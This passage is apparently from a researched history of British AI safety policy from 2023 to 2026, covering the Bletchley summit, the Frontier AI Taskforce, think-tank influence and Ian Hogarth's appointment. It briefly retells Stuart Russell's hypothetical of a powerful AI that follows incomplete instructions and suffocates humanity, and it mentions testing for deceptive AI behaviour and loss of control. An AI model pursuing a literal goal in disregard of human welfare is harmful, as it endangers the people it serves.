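Regulating each use of AI separately, as the government's white paper proposed, does little about the first problem, because a regulator of medicine or banking would only deal with the model after its release. The research paper therefore proposed rules for developers that would require risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring afterwards. It also considered giving a regulator enforcement powers and requiring developers to obtain a licence.

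CLTR presented the paper to No 10, and in September the government adopted the term "frontier AI" and put it in the Taskforce's name. The government also took up the paper's emphasis on outside testing. It did not take up the suggestions for licences and enforcement, so the safety community was probably not running British policy.

CLTR also worked with organisations outside its own circle. In August it published a briefing on AI risk with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI (CETaS and CLTR, 2023). Other researchers at the institute were among the loudest critics of the government's interest in existential risk.

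### Secondments, recruits and partnerships

A secondment is a temporary loan of an employee to another organisation. It can give a department expertise that it could not easily hire, and it places one of the lender's people among the officials who draft policy. GovAI seconded people to DSIT and wrote a number of memos for British policymakers. Its annual report describes this work as a contribution to the summit and the new institute, so the work seems to have mainly helped with decisions that ministers had already made.

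Whittlestone's career shows how small this field was. Before joining the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), she had been deputy director of an AI programme run by two Cambridge centres, one of them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* also lists her as a GovAI affiliate. On 14 November 2023 CLTR announced that she was joining DSIT for one day a week to advise on regulation. CLTR had also contributed to and reviewed parts of the government's paper on safety practices for AI companies, which came out just before the summit. Whittlestone therefore had a chance to influence British policy through three organisations and then from inside DSIT, but her secondment came five months too late to affect the decision to hold a summit.

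Nitarshan Rajkumar's start date is less certain. According to accounts of the network, he advised DSIT from April 2023, but UKTN's report of his departure implies that he joined its predecessor in the summer of 2022. Either way, he was in government before the 24 May meeting. He may also have been the one AI researcher Hogarth found there in June. If anyone with a background in AI safety influenced the department from within before the change, it was probably Rajkumar.

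But his presence in April doesn't show what he told ministers, or that they listened. If he really had been in the department since 2022, he was there while it prepared the white paper, which paid little attention to existential risk. A policy adviser in DSIT was also some distance from Sunak, who made the most important decisions. UKTN's description of Rajkumar as a leading figure behind the summit could easily refer to the months of work after June.

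Others joined once the Taskforce had funding and a mission. Jade Leung, another co-author of the frontier regulation paper, arrived in October 2023 and later became the institute's chief technology officer. The institute also hired people from GovAI's fellowships, which are three-month placements for people new to the field. GovAI took 24 fellows in 2023, twice as many as the year before, which suggests that government interest and the safety community were each helping the other to grow.

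The partnerships came later than most of the criticism implies. In its first progress report, which the UK Government published in September, the Taskforce was still appealing for researchers and planned to increase its team roughly tenfold. Titcomb counted six partner organisations that month. By 30 October, according to Hogarth (2023), there were 11, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. The partners affected what the Taskforce tested and how, but their work for it could not have persuaded Sunak to set it up, because he had already done so.

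### What the safety community could have influenced

The evidence gives the safety community a different share in each of the four decisions.

The influence of these organisations on Sunak's decision to take catastrophic risk seriously was mostly indirect. There is no record of CLTR or GovAI persuading him before May 2023, but they had helped to make the subject respectable in Whitehall. The wider community had also influenced the companies whose heads came to Downing Street. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, for example, Christiano worked there for years, and Tallinn invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did alarm Sunak, some of what they told him had probably come from people who had been discussing extinction for a decade. Influence through the companies is more plausible than influence through any British think tank, though it is almost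 impossible to measure.

The case that these organisations influenced the decision to hold a summit is weak. GovAI's paper on what the summit should try to achieve, its remarks at Bletchley and CLTR's contribution to the safety paper all came after Sunak had announced the summit. Someone from the community may have suggested a summit privately in May, but nobody involved has described such a conversation.

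The evidence for these organisations' influence on the Taskforce is mixed. Safety was already in its job description on 24 May, before the known secondments and partnerships. The catastrophic-risk community later supplied many of its researchers and methods, including the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities, which Whittlestone and others had set out in a paper that month. Without those people, the Taskforce might have spent its £100 million much more slowly or gone back to building British capability.

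Judging by the timing, the safety community is most likely to have influenced the decision to limit the summit to frontier risks. The frontier regulation paper came out in July, CLTR took it to No 10, and the government was using its central term by September. The safety community had access to government and a specific proposal while the summit's scope was still undecided. The AI companies were using the same language by then, so the paper's influence is difficult to separate from theirs.

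### The complaint about narrow advice

Some critics worried less about funding links than about the government taking advice from too narrow a group. They included Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. Luke Kemp shared the concern, although he was affiliated with the Cambridge centre and had spent years studying catastrophic risk.

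Even without improper influence, honest experts with similar training, friends and donors can all make the same mistake. People who have spent ten years thinking about loss of control will probably notice signs of it that others miss, but they may be slower to notice a benefits system that wrongly accuses people of fraud. They may also agree too readily about which remedies are realistic.

The government gave the critics some evidence. In September 2023, while the Taskforce was recruiting, it emerged that ministers had disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had existed for five years to deal with problems such as bias in AI. The government could have kept the board while building up expertise in frontier risk, since the board would have cost very little compared with the Taskforce's £100 million.

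CLTR came to agree with part of the complaint. In its account of the summit, it welcomed the agreements at Bletchley but asked the government to draw on "a wider base of civil society expertise and perspectives" when judging the companies. It thought governments were relying too much on the companies to define safety. It also wanted regulation, but the government still had no plans for a law. By then CLTR had a staff member in DSIT one day a week.

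## Britain's position after Brexit and the decision to host a summit

By June 2023 many governments had heard the warnings about AI, but Britain's was the one that offered to hold a global summit about them. Some of its reasons may have had little to do with AI. Britain had left the European Union in 2020 and wanted to show that it still mattered. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), a Washington Post article carried by ITPro Today, reported that observers saw Sunak's AI policy as "a quest to recapture clout" and "a blatant economic calculation".

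### What Britain lacked and what it had

After leaving the EU, Britain had no say over the AI Act, the law the EU was drafting to govern AI, though British companies would have to follow it to sell in Europe. When a market is big enough, foreign companies often apply its rules everywhere, because that is easier than making a separate product or giving up the customers. This is known as the Brussels effect. Ritchie and colleagues think a similar "London Effect" in AI is less likely, because Britain is a much smaller market and a company that disliked its rules could leave.

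Britain had no leading AI company under its own control. Google owned DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic were American. Other governments could also leave Britain out of talks on AI, as American and EU officials did when they met in Sweden in May to discuss rules and safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023). In broadcast interviews in Washington in June, Sunak denied that British influence was waning. He cited his meeting with the heads of the three AI companies as proof that he was already taking a "leadership role", and told the BBC that no democratic country except the United States was as strong in AI.

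The government's claims about Britain's strength in AI had some basis. Google had just put its whole AI division under Demis Hassabis in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices there that spring. Britain also had some of the world's best universities and GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, whose director later joined the Taskforce's advisory board. Few countries could bring together AI experts and intelligence officials in this way. The government often said that Britain ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China, but it was far behind China. By the government's figures, the British AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy, a small fraction of one per cent.

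These strengths were more useful for testing AI models and bringing people together to discuss them than for making rules that everyone else would have to follow.

### Why AI safety was an open role

The EU had been working on AI policy for about five years by 2023, and in June the European Parliament expanded its draft of the AI Act to include duties for providers of general-purpose systems. Britain could not overtake the EU on legislation. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, but it had no settled policy on the dangers of the models its own companies were building. President Biden did not issue his executive order on AI until 30 October 2023, two days before Sunak's summit.

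In 2023 Britain was already taking part in four sets of international talks on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had agreed principles for AI in 2019. The Global Partnership on AI, of which Britain was a founding member, had promoted responsible development since 2020, and the G7 had just started its Hiroshima process. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes Britain as a contributor to those negotiations. But Britain had no forum of its own, and none of the existing ones centred on catastrophic risk.

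British politicians had wanted to lead on AI for years before the alarm about it in May 2023 and Sunak's meeting with the company heads. Theresa May's government promised in 2017 that Britain would "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". In 2021 Oliver Dowden, then the minister for digital policy, wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". The April 2023 announcement of £100 million for the Taskforce was mostly about building British capability, but it also included the hope that Britain would become "a global standard bearer for AI safety".

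This is good evidence for the positioning explanation, but the explanation's main weakness is timing. Britain's small market, its universities and its wish to be noticed hardly changed between 2020 and 2023, yet the summits that the Lords and Boris Johnson had proposed never took place. National positioning can explain why a British government would like the idea of a summit, but explaining why one finally went ahead also requires the events of spring 2023.

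### From Downing Street to the White House

The government announced the summit on 7 June, two weeks after Sunak met the company heads on 24 May. Accounts differ over who first had the idea, but the timing left little room for the usual months of consultation with other departments and foreign governments. Sunak had already said publicly that he would raise AI with Biden in Washington, and on 5 June Matt Clifford told TalkTV that AI could produce new recipes for biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which in two years could "kill many humans".

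Sunak arrived on 6 June for his first official visit to the United States as Prime Minister. His early trips had been to European capitals, partly to repair relations with France and the European Commission. Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* describes a "grand plan" for AI with three parts:

- an international summit in Britain that autumn;
- a global watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites;
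- an international research body linked to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Bloomberg added that Sunak hoped to have the watchdog in London. This fits the positioning explanation very well, because someone concerned only about the danger would not much mind where the watchdog was based. A summit was easier to arrange because it needed only guests, whereas a watchdog with real powers would have needed a treaty and a research laboratory would have needed a great deal of money.

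The government announced the summit on 7 June, the day before Sunak met Biden. Officials had probably cleared the idea with the White House beforehand, since it would have been reckless to announce it without knowing what the Americans thought. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions neither the watchdog nor the research body, and gives no venue and no date beyond "this autumn". The subject was also still fairly open, since the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems".

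The release combines concern about AI's dangers with promotion of Britain's AI industry. It begins with the summit and the experts who had warned the previous week that AI could endanger humanity, then turns to the industry's size and the claim that leaving the EU "allows us to act more quickly and agilely". It also included more scholarships for British and American students. Palantir, an American company that makes data analysis software for governments and businesses, announced in the same release that Britain would be its European headquarters for AI development. Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the summit, and a Microsoft executive said international agreement would help create confidence in AI.

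At a joint press conference with Sunak on 8 June, Biden gave him the backing he had come for. According to LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks*, Biden said that the people who designed AI were themselves worried about it "getting out of hand", and added, "we're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall". The two leaders also signed the Atlantic Declaration, an economic partnership that covered AI and other new technologies. According to *UK Signs Atlantic Declaration* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the declaration confirmed that Britain would host the summit and that companies and researchers would attend as well as governments.

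But the declaration also endorsed the OECD, the United Nations, the Global Partnership, the G7 process and the Council of Europe as places to deal with AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UK-US Atlantic Declaration including cooperation on artificial intelligence*. Biden had agreed to let Britain lead one of several international discussions of AI. His support required very little of him and gave the United States a friendly host for a discussion that might otherwise have happened in Brussels or Geneva.

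The US president's statement that America was looking to Britain to lead could help Sunak, who was facing questions about Britain's position after Brexit. The BBC (2023) reported that its political editor, Chris Mason, asked him whether the Atlantic Declaration was an admission that Britain had failed to get a full free-trade deal with the United States. Sunak answered that it was about what would benefit people "as quickly as possible". He described Britain after Brexit as an ally that was "confident, proud and free".

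### Growth and safety at London Tech Week

Sunak also needed economic growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, saw "significant structural challenges", including slow productivity growth and stagnant business investment. Inflation was still high. Technology was one of the few parts of the economy that seemed likely to grow quickly. Four days after the press conference with Biden, Sunak gave the opening speech at London Tech Week, an annual industry event where most of the audience wanted to hear about the economic side of technology.

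Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, began with his goal of making Britain "the best country in the world to start, grow, and invest in tech businesses". He said that growth was one of his five priorities and that Britain had produced 134 "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, in ten years. He said the "single most important reason" for innovators to choose Britain was leadership, by which he meant a government that understood what they were trying to do.

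Sunak raised the dangers of AI about halfway through the speech and connected them to the rest of it by saying that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He then compared his summit with the United Nations climate conferences and said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation".

Sunak's promise to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation was strange, because the government had no plans to regulate the companies that built frontier models. He may have been thinking of the watchdog he hoped to bring to London, or he may have used "regulation" loosely to mean any international arrangement for keeping AI safe. In either case, the rules did not exist yet, and his audience had been told for months that Britain would regulate AI more lightly than the EU.

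The government argued that safety and growth belonged together because people will not use a technology they do not trust. A serious accident could therefore kill people and also deprive Britain of the benefits of AI. In a discussion paper published before the summit, officials called "a loss of trust" in AI "the overarching risk". A reputation for careful testing might also attract companies that needed their models tested and researchers who could test them. Sunak was also hosting technology businesses at Downing Street during London Tech Week, according to the UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*.

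The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Airlines benefit from aviation safety because few people would fly without it. But passengers trust aircraft partly because the law stops unsafe ones from flying, which Sunak didn't mention. He could avoid the conflict between safety and investment because his measures required very little of the companies. If a test had found a dangerous model and its developer had wanted to release it anyway, the government would have had to decide whether safety or investment came first.

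Dragos Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, criticised Britain's approach, saying it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI and "do nothing about it". He also thought that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until the pause letter of March 2023. Reggie Babin, a lawyer who had worked for the Democratic leader in the US Senate, was more sympathetic. He thought the British were "very much invested in growing the sector" and might hesitate to limit AI now for fear of losing its later benefits. Tudorache was defending his own law, and he exaggerated in saying that Britain did nothing, since it was already hiring people to test models. Babin's description closely fits the London Tech Week speech.

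### An opportunity and a gamble

Shabbir Merali made the positioning argument most clearly. He had developed AI strategy at the Foreign Office before moving to Onward, a think tank close to the Conservatives. He told Titcomb in September 2023 that AI safety was "a big opportunity for global Britain", since the country had a real chance of leading on it. "Global Britain" was the Conservative slogan for an outward-looking country after Brexit. Merali added that it would be "strange not to focus on existential risk", because people would want a state to have expertise in it.

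Companies and universities can study bias in a hiring program, but they cannot lawfully look at classified information about nuclear weapons, and nobody expects them to protect a country from attack. If Merali was right, the subject suited Britain partly because it was proper work for a government. A minister could accept both parts of his argument without using one as an excuse for the other.

Others in Sunak's party were interested in the role. PoliticsHome reported on an event at the Conservative conference that autumn called "Does AI offer a new global role for Britain". Alicia Kearns, the Conservative chair of the foreign affairs committee, said there that the government needed to "actually follow through" with the summit. In *AI Safety Summit*, O'Sullivan (2023) of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, wanted Britain to take on a "problem-solving role" in AI governance, a more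 modest ambition than being the home of AI regulation.

Writing for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) doubted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that Britain could lead in the medium term, given that the United States, the EU and China were all important players. He also asked how a country that had not worked out its own policy could lead the development of a global one. Kamala Harris had confirmed her attendance only a week before the summit. Still, Gill thought Sunak should "be taken at his word" that AI mattered.

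Gill wrote that the gamble would have paid off if "in three years' time" Britain was at the forefront of an international network that set the global agenda on AI, modelled on the panel that advises governments on climate science. By October 2026, when those three years ended, more than 100 experts were contributing to the International AI Safety Report, which began with the summit, with support from an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments. Several other countries had founded institutes like Britain's.

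Others were setting the agenda alongside Britain. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes a "cacophony" in 2026, with Japan leading a safety project for the G7, the EU promoting its AI Act as a global benchmark and the United States running its own tests. Gill's bet succeeded scientifically but only partly succeeded politically.

### Why not a summit on innovation or ethics?

Britain's wish for an international role does not explain why it chose AI risk as the summit's subject, since a summit on almost any aspect of AI would have brought it attention. The Lords had suggested ethics. Sunak himself preferred to talk about opportunities, and a conference on curing diseases with AI would have pleased investors without raising the subject of extinction. France later showed that a middle-sized country could bring world leaders together without dwelling on catastrophe. It hosted the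 third summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025, and asked countries to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

Shortly before the summit, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told the Washington Post that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of other forums such as the G7. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU were already working on AI ethics. Every government favoured innovation, and the United States had far more to show for it than Britain, so extreme risk was the remaining subject. France had an easier task when it hosted a summit in 2025, because Britain had already established that AI deserved one.

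White's reply is persuasive about why safety was attractive, but he was explaining the focus in October, nearly five months after an announcement that mentioned frontier systems as only one of the risks. The gap he described also existed in 2022, when no minister tried to fill it. Governments may leave a subject alone because they haven't thought of it or because they think it is silly, and in early 2023 a prime minister who invited the world to discuss rogue AI risked looking ridiculous. Hinton, the company heads and the extinction statement made that much less likely. Without them, a government looking only for prestige would probably have picked a less risky subject.

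### What later governments did

Sunak lost office in July 2024, which allows a rough test of why Britain took an interest in AI safety. If the interest was his personal enthusiasm, it should have faded when he left. If it came from Britain's position, his successors should have kept the policies that gave Britain influence and changed those that annoyed the allies it depended on.

Labour, under Keir Starmer, had promised to go further than Sunak, with a manifesto commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". As Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, Peter Kyle had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". As minister, he pointed out that some companies were spending more on innovation than the whole British state, and said that dealing with them called for "a sense of humility". The promised law did not arrive in the first session of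 Parliament. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Starmer asked Clifford to write a plan for using AI in the economy, and introduced it with a position close to Sunak's, saying that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

Labour also kept the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the White House, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. The government then renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa calls this a "sharp turn" away from AI safety and towards American priorities. She writes that the institute now focuses only on security, has removed phrases such as "societal impacts" from its public material, and joined the Americans in proposing to rename the international network of safety institutes,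 a proposal the other members rejected. Ritchie and colleagues also think the government may have wanted to match the language of its American allies, but they conclude that the institute's "fundamental objectives remained unchanged".

Both accounts can be partly right, because they concern different kinds of risk. The institute seems to have lost interest in bias and unfair outcomes, while its work on weapons, cyberattacks and control continued. Later evidence weakens Rachovitsa's claim that only security remained. In a letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November 2026, the institute's leaders warned that there were "no known methods" for making sure that an AI model always does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). This warning concerns loss of control, the most extreme risk Sunak had listed at the Royal Society.

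A government could decline to sign the Paris statement about inclusive and sustainable AI and still be worried about catastrophe, so Britain's refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. It does show how much Britain cared about staying close to Washington, which it had a practical reason to do by then. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, said in September 2026 that Britain had "special access to American AI models" through the institute, which was partly why the government would want to remain "in lock step" with the United States. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, argue that this access helps national security and growth as well as prestige. They count more than 12,500 jobs in the British industry for checking AI systems that has grown up around the institute. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI when he wrote this.

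Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister who replaced Starmer in July 2026, has taken up Sunak's aim of an international role for Britain. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he would use it to broker an agreement on AI. He made the positioning argument almost unaltered when he told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" between the powers. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that he supported this by citing Britain's position as America's closest ally, its friends in the EU, its work with China and India, its seat on the Security Council, and its membership of the Commonwealth and a Pacific trade pact.

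Burnham was also taking a risk that Sunak had not. Biden had publicly asked Britain to lead, whereas Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Burnham did hold back from joining an initiative on global rules led by Norway and Finland and backed by more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada. Critics said these countries were Britain's natural allies. But a government that only wanted to please Washington would have dropped the subject.

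On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four proposed parts. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is being used for good and kept away from criminals. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda.

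Much of this resembles the spring of 2023. Two days before his announcement, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis about what they were seeing in their research. As in 2023, his stated reason was a change in the technology. He said that AI that could improve itself had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The policy cannot have depended on Sunak's enthusiasm alone, since two prime ministers from the opposing party kept most of it. Britain's position is a good explanation for what they kept, because the institute gave a middle-sized country access and influence that it could not easily get otherwise. It explains less about why Sunak started, since he had no institute to protect when he flew to Washington. By 2024 AISI existed and had a good reputation, so his successors gained a lot by continuing and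 would have lost something by stopping. The people had also changed less than the governments. Henry de Zoete, the director who signed the letter of 29 November, had been Sunak's adviser on AI.

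## Ian Hogarth and the change in the Taskforce's purpose

The institute whose expertise Burnham now offers to other countries began in April 2023 as a £100 million taskforce to help Britain build and use foundation models. By mid-June the government was calling it a safety project, with the same budget. It had also appointed a chair, Ian Hogarth, who had just written that AI could destroy the human race.

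### Three descriptions of the Taskforce

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the government's AI Council called for rapid action to build national capability in foundation models. A group led by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, followed up in April with the council's briefing note, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). The council wanted to position Britain for "international leadership" in the technology.

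Ministers had similar aims when they announced the Taskforce's funding on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised "sovereign" capabilities that public services could use. The Taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and would start its first pilots within six months. It would also help direct the far larger sum that Hunt had set aside for computing power.

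Safety was in the April announcement too. Donelan said that Britain's greatest capability would be in making these systems safe and reliable, and that this was "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". Her promise could be read to cover the Taskforce's later work, but the main reason given for safety in April was that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. Ministers did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Finding out whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen takes different people from making a hospital chatbot reliable, though both are safety work.

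The table compares the April announcement with the UK government's 18 June notice of Hogarth's appointment and with his first progress report, DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), of 7 September.

| | 24 April | 18 June | 7 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Build "sovereign" capability and spread the use of foundation models | "Lead vital AI safety research" | "Evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" |
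| First results | Pilots in public services within six months | Safety research before the summit | Assessments of frontier risks before the summit |
| Why safety matters | People will not adopt AI they do not trust | AI carries risks that call for international guardrails | More capable models could add to cyber and biological threats |

The June notice kept much of April's language, including the "extraordinary opportunities" of foundation models, but no longer included the word "sovereign" or the pilots. By September, mentions of growth had almost disappeared too. Ministers changed their language more slowly than Hogarth. In a written statement to Parliament that month, they reported the Taskforce's new name but still said its £100 million was to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

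The biggest change in wording came on 12 June, six days before the government announced a chair. Think Digital Partners' *PM Rishi Sunak throws weight behind AI plans* (2023) quotes Sunak telling London Tech Week that the £100 million meant "more funding to AI safety". The government's release for the speech said the Taskforce would "lead on cutting-edge AI safety in the UK". Techzine's *British PM kicks off London Tech Week with AI safety project* (2023) reports that Sunak had already written on Twitter that the £100 million was more than any other country spent, a claim he repeated at the Royal Society in October.

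The Taskforce's limited budget was a good practical reason for the change. Hogarth later said in an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) that companies were spending $100 million "just on a single training run". The Taskforce's whole budget was about $126 million, enough for roughly one attempt at a leading model, with little left for staff. Safety research was "much less capital-intensive", he said, and the same sum made Britain the largest state funder in the field by his reckoning. The June notice does not give this reason, and Hogarth may have worked it out only after he had the job. But the budget problem already existed in April, and anyone planning a sovereign rival to GPT-4 would have encountered it fairly soon.

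### The investor who wanted to slow down

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning during his master's degree. In 2007 he co-founded Songkick, which helped people find concerts. Warner Music bought it in 2017, according to Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). From 2018 he co-wrote the *State of AI* report, an annual review of progress in the field, and he later co-founded Plural, a firm that invests in start-ups. By 2023 he had invested in more than 50 AI companies.

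Hogarth told TIME that his worry came from these investments. He spent time with the people building AI and learned things about where it was going that the public could not see, which made him "quite uncomfortable".

He set out his worries that April in a Financial Times essay titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", less than two weeks before the government announced the Taskforce's funding. By God-like AI he meant a system that could be "beyond our control or understanding", as quoted in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). He described two paths to disaster, one already harming particular groups of people and another that could quickly affect all life on Earth.

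To explain the second path, Hogarth borrowed an example from Stuart Russell. Suppose the United Nations asks a very capable AI to make the oceans less acidic, and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The AI designs a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. Nobody is malicious and the AI does exactly what it was told, but the instructions were incomplete, and a sufficiently powerful system could carry them out before anyone noticed.

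Hogarth therefore wanted companies to spend more on alignment, the research that tries to make AI pursue what people intend. He also wanted them to cooperate instead of racing, and to accept some government oversight. He owned shares in several of the companies he was asking to slow down, including Anthropic. The shares gave him a reason to want the race to continue, which makes the essay harder to dismiss as self-interest, although a cynic could reply that Anthropic presented itself as the careful company.

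Hogarth's record would have suited either version of the Taskforce. A minister who wanted sovereign capability could have hired him for Songkick, Plural and his 50 investments, and one who wanted safety could have hired him for his essay. But the government almost certainly knew about the essay, and he would have been a strange choice of chair for anyone who mainly wanted Britain to catch up.

### The appointment

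The government announced the appointment on Sunday 18 June, but Hogarth had already started. DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, gives his first day as 12 June, the day Sunak spoke at London Tech Week, but elsewhere dates the appointment to 14 June. Sky News had also named him before the announcement, as BusinessCloud's report on Sunak's speech already cited its story.

Three people had a documented part in the appointment. Clifford was advising on the Taskforce while ministers looked for a chair. Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary at DSIT (the department's most senior civil servant), examined Hogarth's investments. Sunak seems to have given Hogarth his instructions, which Hogarth recalled in evidence that appears in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023): "You report to me and the Secretary of State for DSIT." He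 was to build a research team quickly and help the government work out suitable guardrails. The government did not say who had first suggested him.

The reporting line to Sunak was older than Blair and Hague's recommendation, since the April announcement had already promised it.

The UK government also promised that Hogarth would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. This was partly presentation, because his Taskforce was still part of DSIT, Munby was responsible for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied, according to a background note in the progress report. The comparison was also imperfect because the Vaccine Taskforce had bought products that companies wanted to sell, while Hogarth needed scarce researchers and companies' permission to test their models.

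Hogarth started recruiting publicly on the day of the announcement, with a Twitter thread explaining why he was taking the job and "how you might be able to help us" (Tech Monitor reproduced the first post). About two months later he told TIME that salaries had not been much of an obstacle, because a community of researchers had been "waiting for an opportunity to do this kind of public service". He was less optimistic when he spoke to the Lords, saying that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much in the private sector and that hiring them was "a real challenge".

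### Shares, sales and the Lords' questions

Hogarth took no pay, but the job would let him see companies' models before release and influence policy towards them. According to the register, four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic, one of the three companies that had promised Britain access to its models;
- Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion;
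- Conjecture and Lakera, two smaller companies working on AI safety and security.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company whose chief executive had praised the Taskforce in the April announcement, although officials thought it lay outside the scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged not to gain personally from them. DSIT based the sales on the share prices in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. This probably cost him a great deal of money, because Anthropic has grown so much since then.

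Hogarth remained a partner at Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the Taskforce's scope. He also kept investments that officials considered unrelated to the Taskforce's work. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, deciding which investments are unrelated requires some judgment.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked about this on 12 September. She was friendly and said some conflict of interest was inevitable if people from industry were to take public roles, but she suggested that DSIT publish the details to protect Hogarth. He welcomed the idea and said he and Munby had tried to be "whiter than white". He also admitted to "some definite lunacy" in accepting an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares.

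Stowell wrote to DSIT ten days later. In her reply of 19 October, Munby (2023) summarised the approach but named none of the companies and refused to publish the statement that she and Hogarth had signed, calling it commercially sensitive. She wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, four months after the government had said these would apply from the start of his role. Selling shares in private companies takes time, and the June price removed most of the temptation, but the public could not check this while Hogarth was building the Taskforce and preparing for the summit. DSIT's register now names the companies and explains how the department set the price, and it is not obvious what harm publishing those details in October 2023 would have done.

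Hogarth's evidence at the hearing counts in his favour, because it was unhelpful to Stability AI, a company in which he had invested and whose main product was an open image generator. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who sat beside him, "particularly" welcomed his appointment and argued for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Hogarth saw good in them too, but he told the committee that criminals had adapted some open image generators to make child sexual abuse material.

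### Eleven weeks

When he published his progress report on 7 September, Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". He announced that it was being renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce because of the "potentially significant frontier risks" it existed to assess.

Hogarth measured the team's growth in years of experience. In June he had found only one AI researcher among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of experience between them. This was an achievement by the standards of government hiring, but the figure makes the team sound bigger than it was. Hogarth told the Lords that it had ten people with expertise at the frontier, so they averaged roughly five years each.

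Lawrence, giving evidence at the same hearing, said he felt "a little annoyed" by talk of missing expertise. He had worked with the government for seven years, and public money already supported university researchers and the Alan Turing Institute. Hogarth's count covered only DSIT's own staff. Both men had a point, because Britain had plenty of AI researchers but very few who had tested the largest models, most of which were inside companies.

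Yarin Gal became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford. Ollie Ilott, who had run Sunak's domestic private office at No 10, became the Taskforce's director. Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the American atomic bomb project. Ilott's move is some of the best evidence that Sunak cared about the Taskforce, because prime ministers do not usually give up senior members of their own office to a body they think is just for show.

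The advisory board had seven members:

- Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI;
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center;
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ;
- Matt Collins, a Deputy National Security Adviser;
- Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security;
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges;
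- Matt Clifford, as vice-chair.

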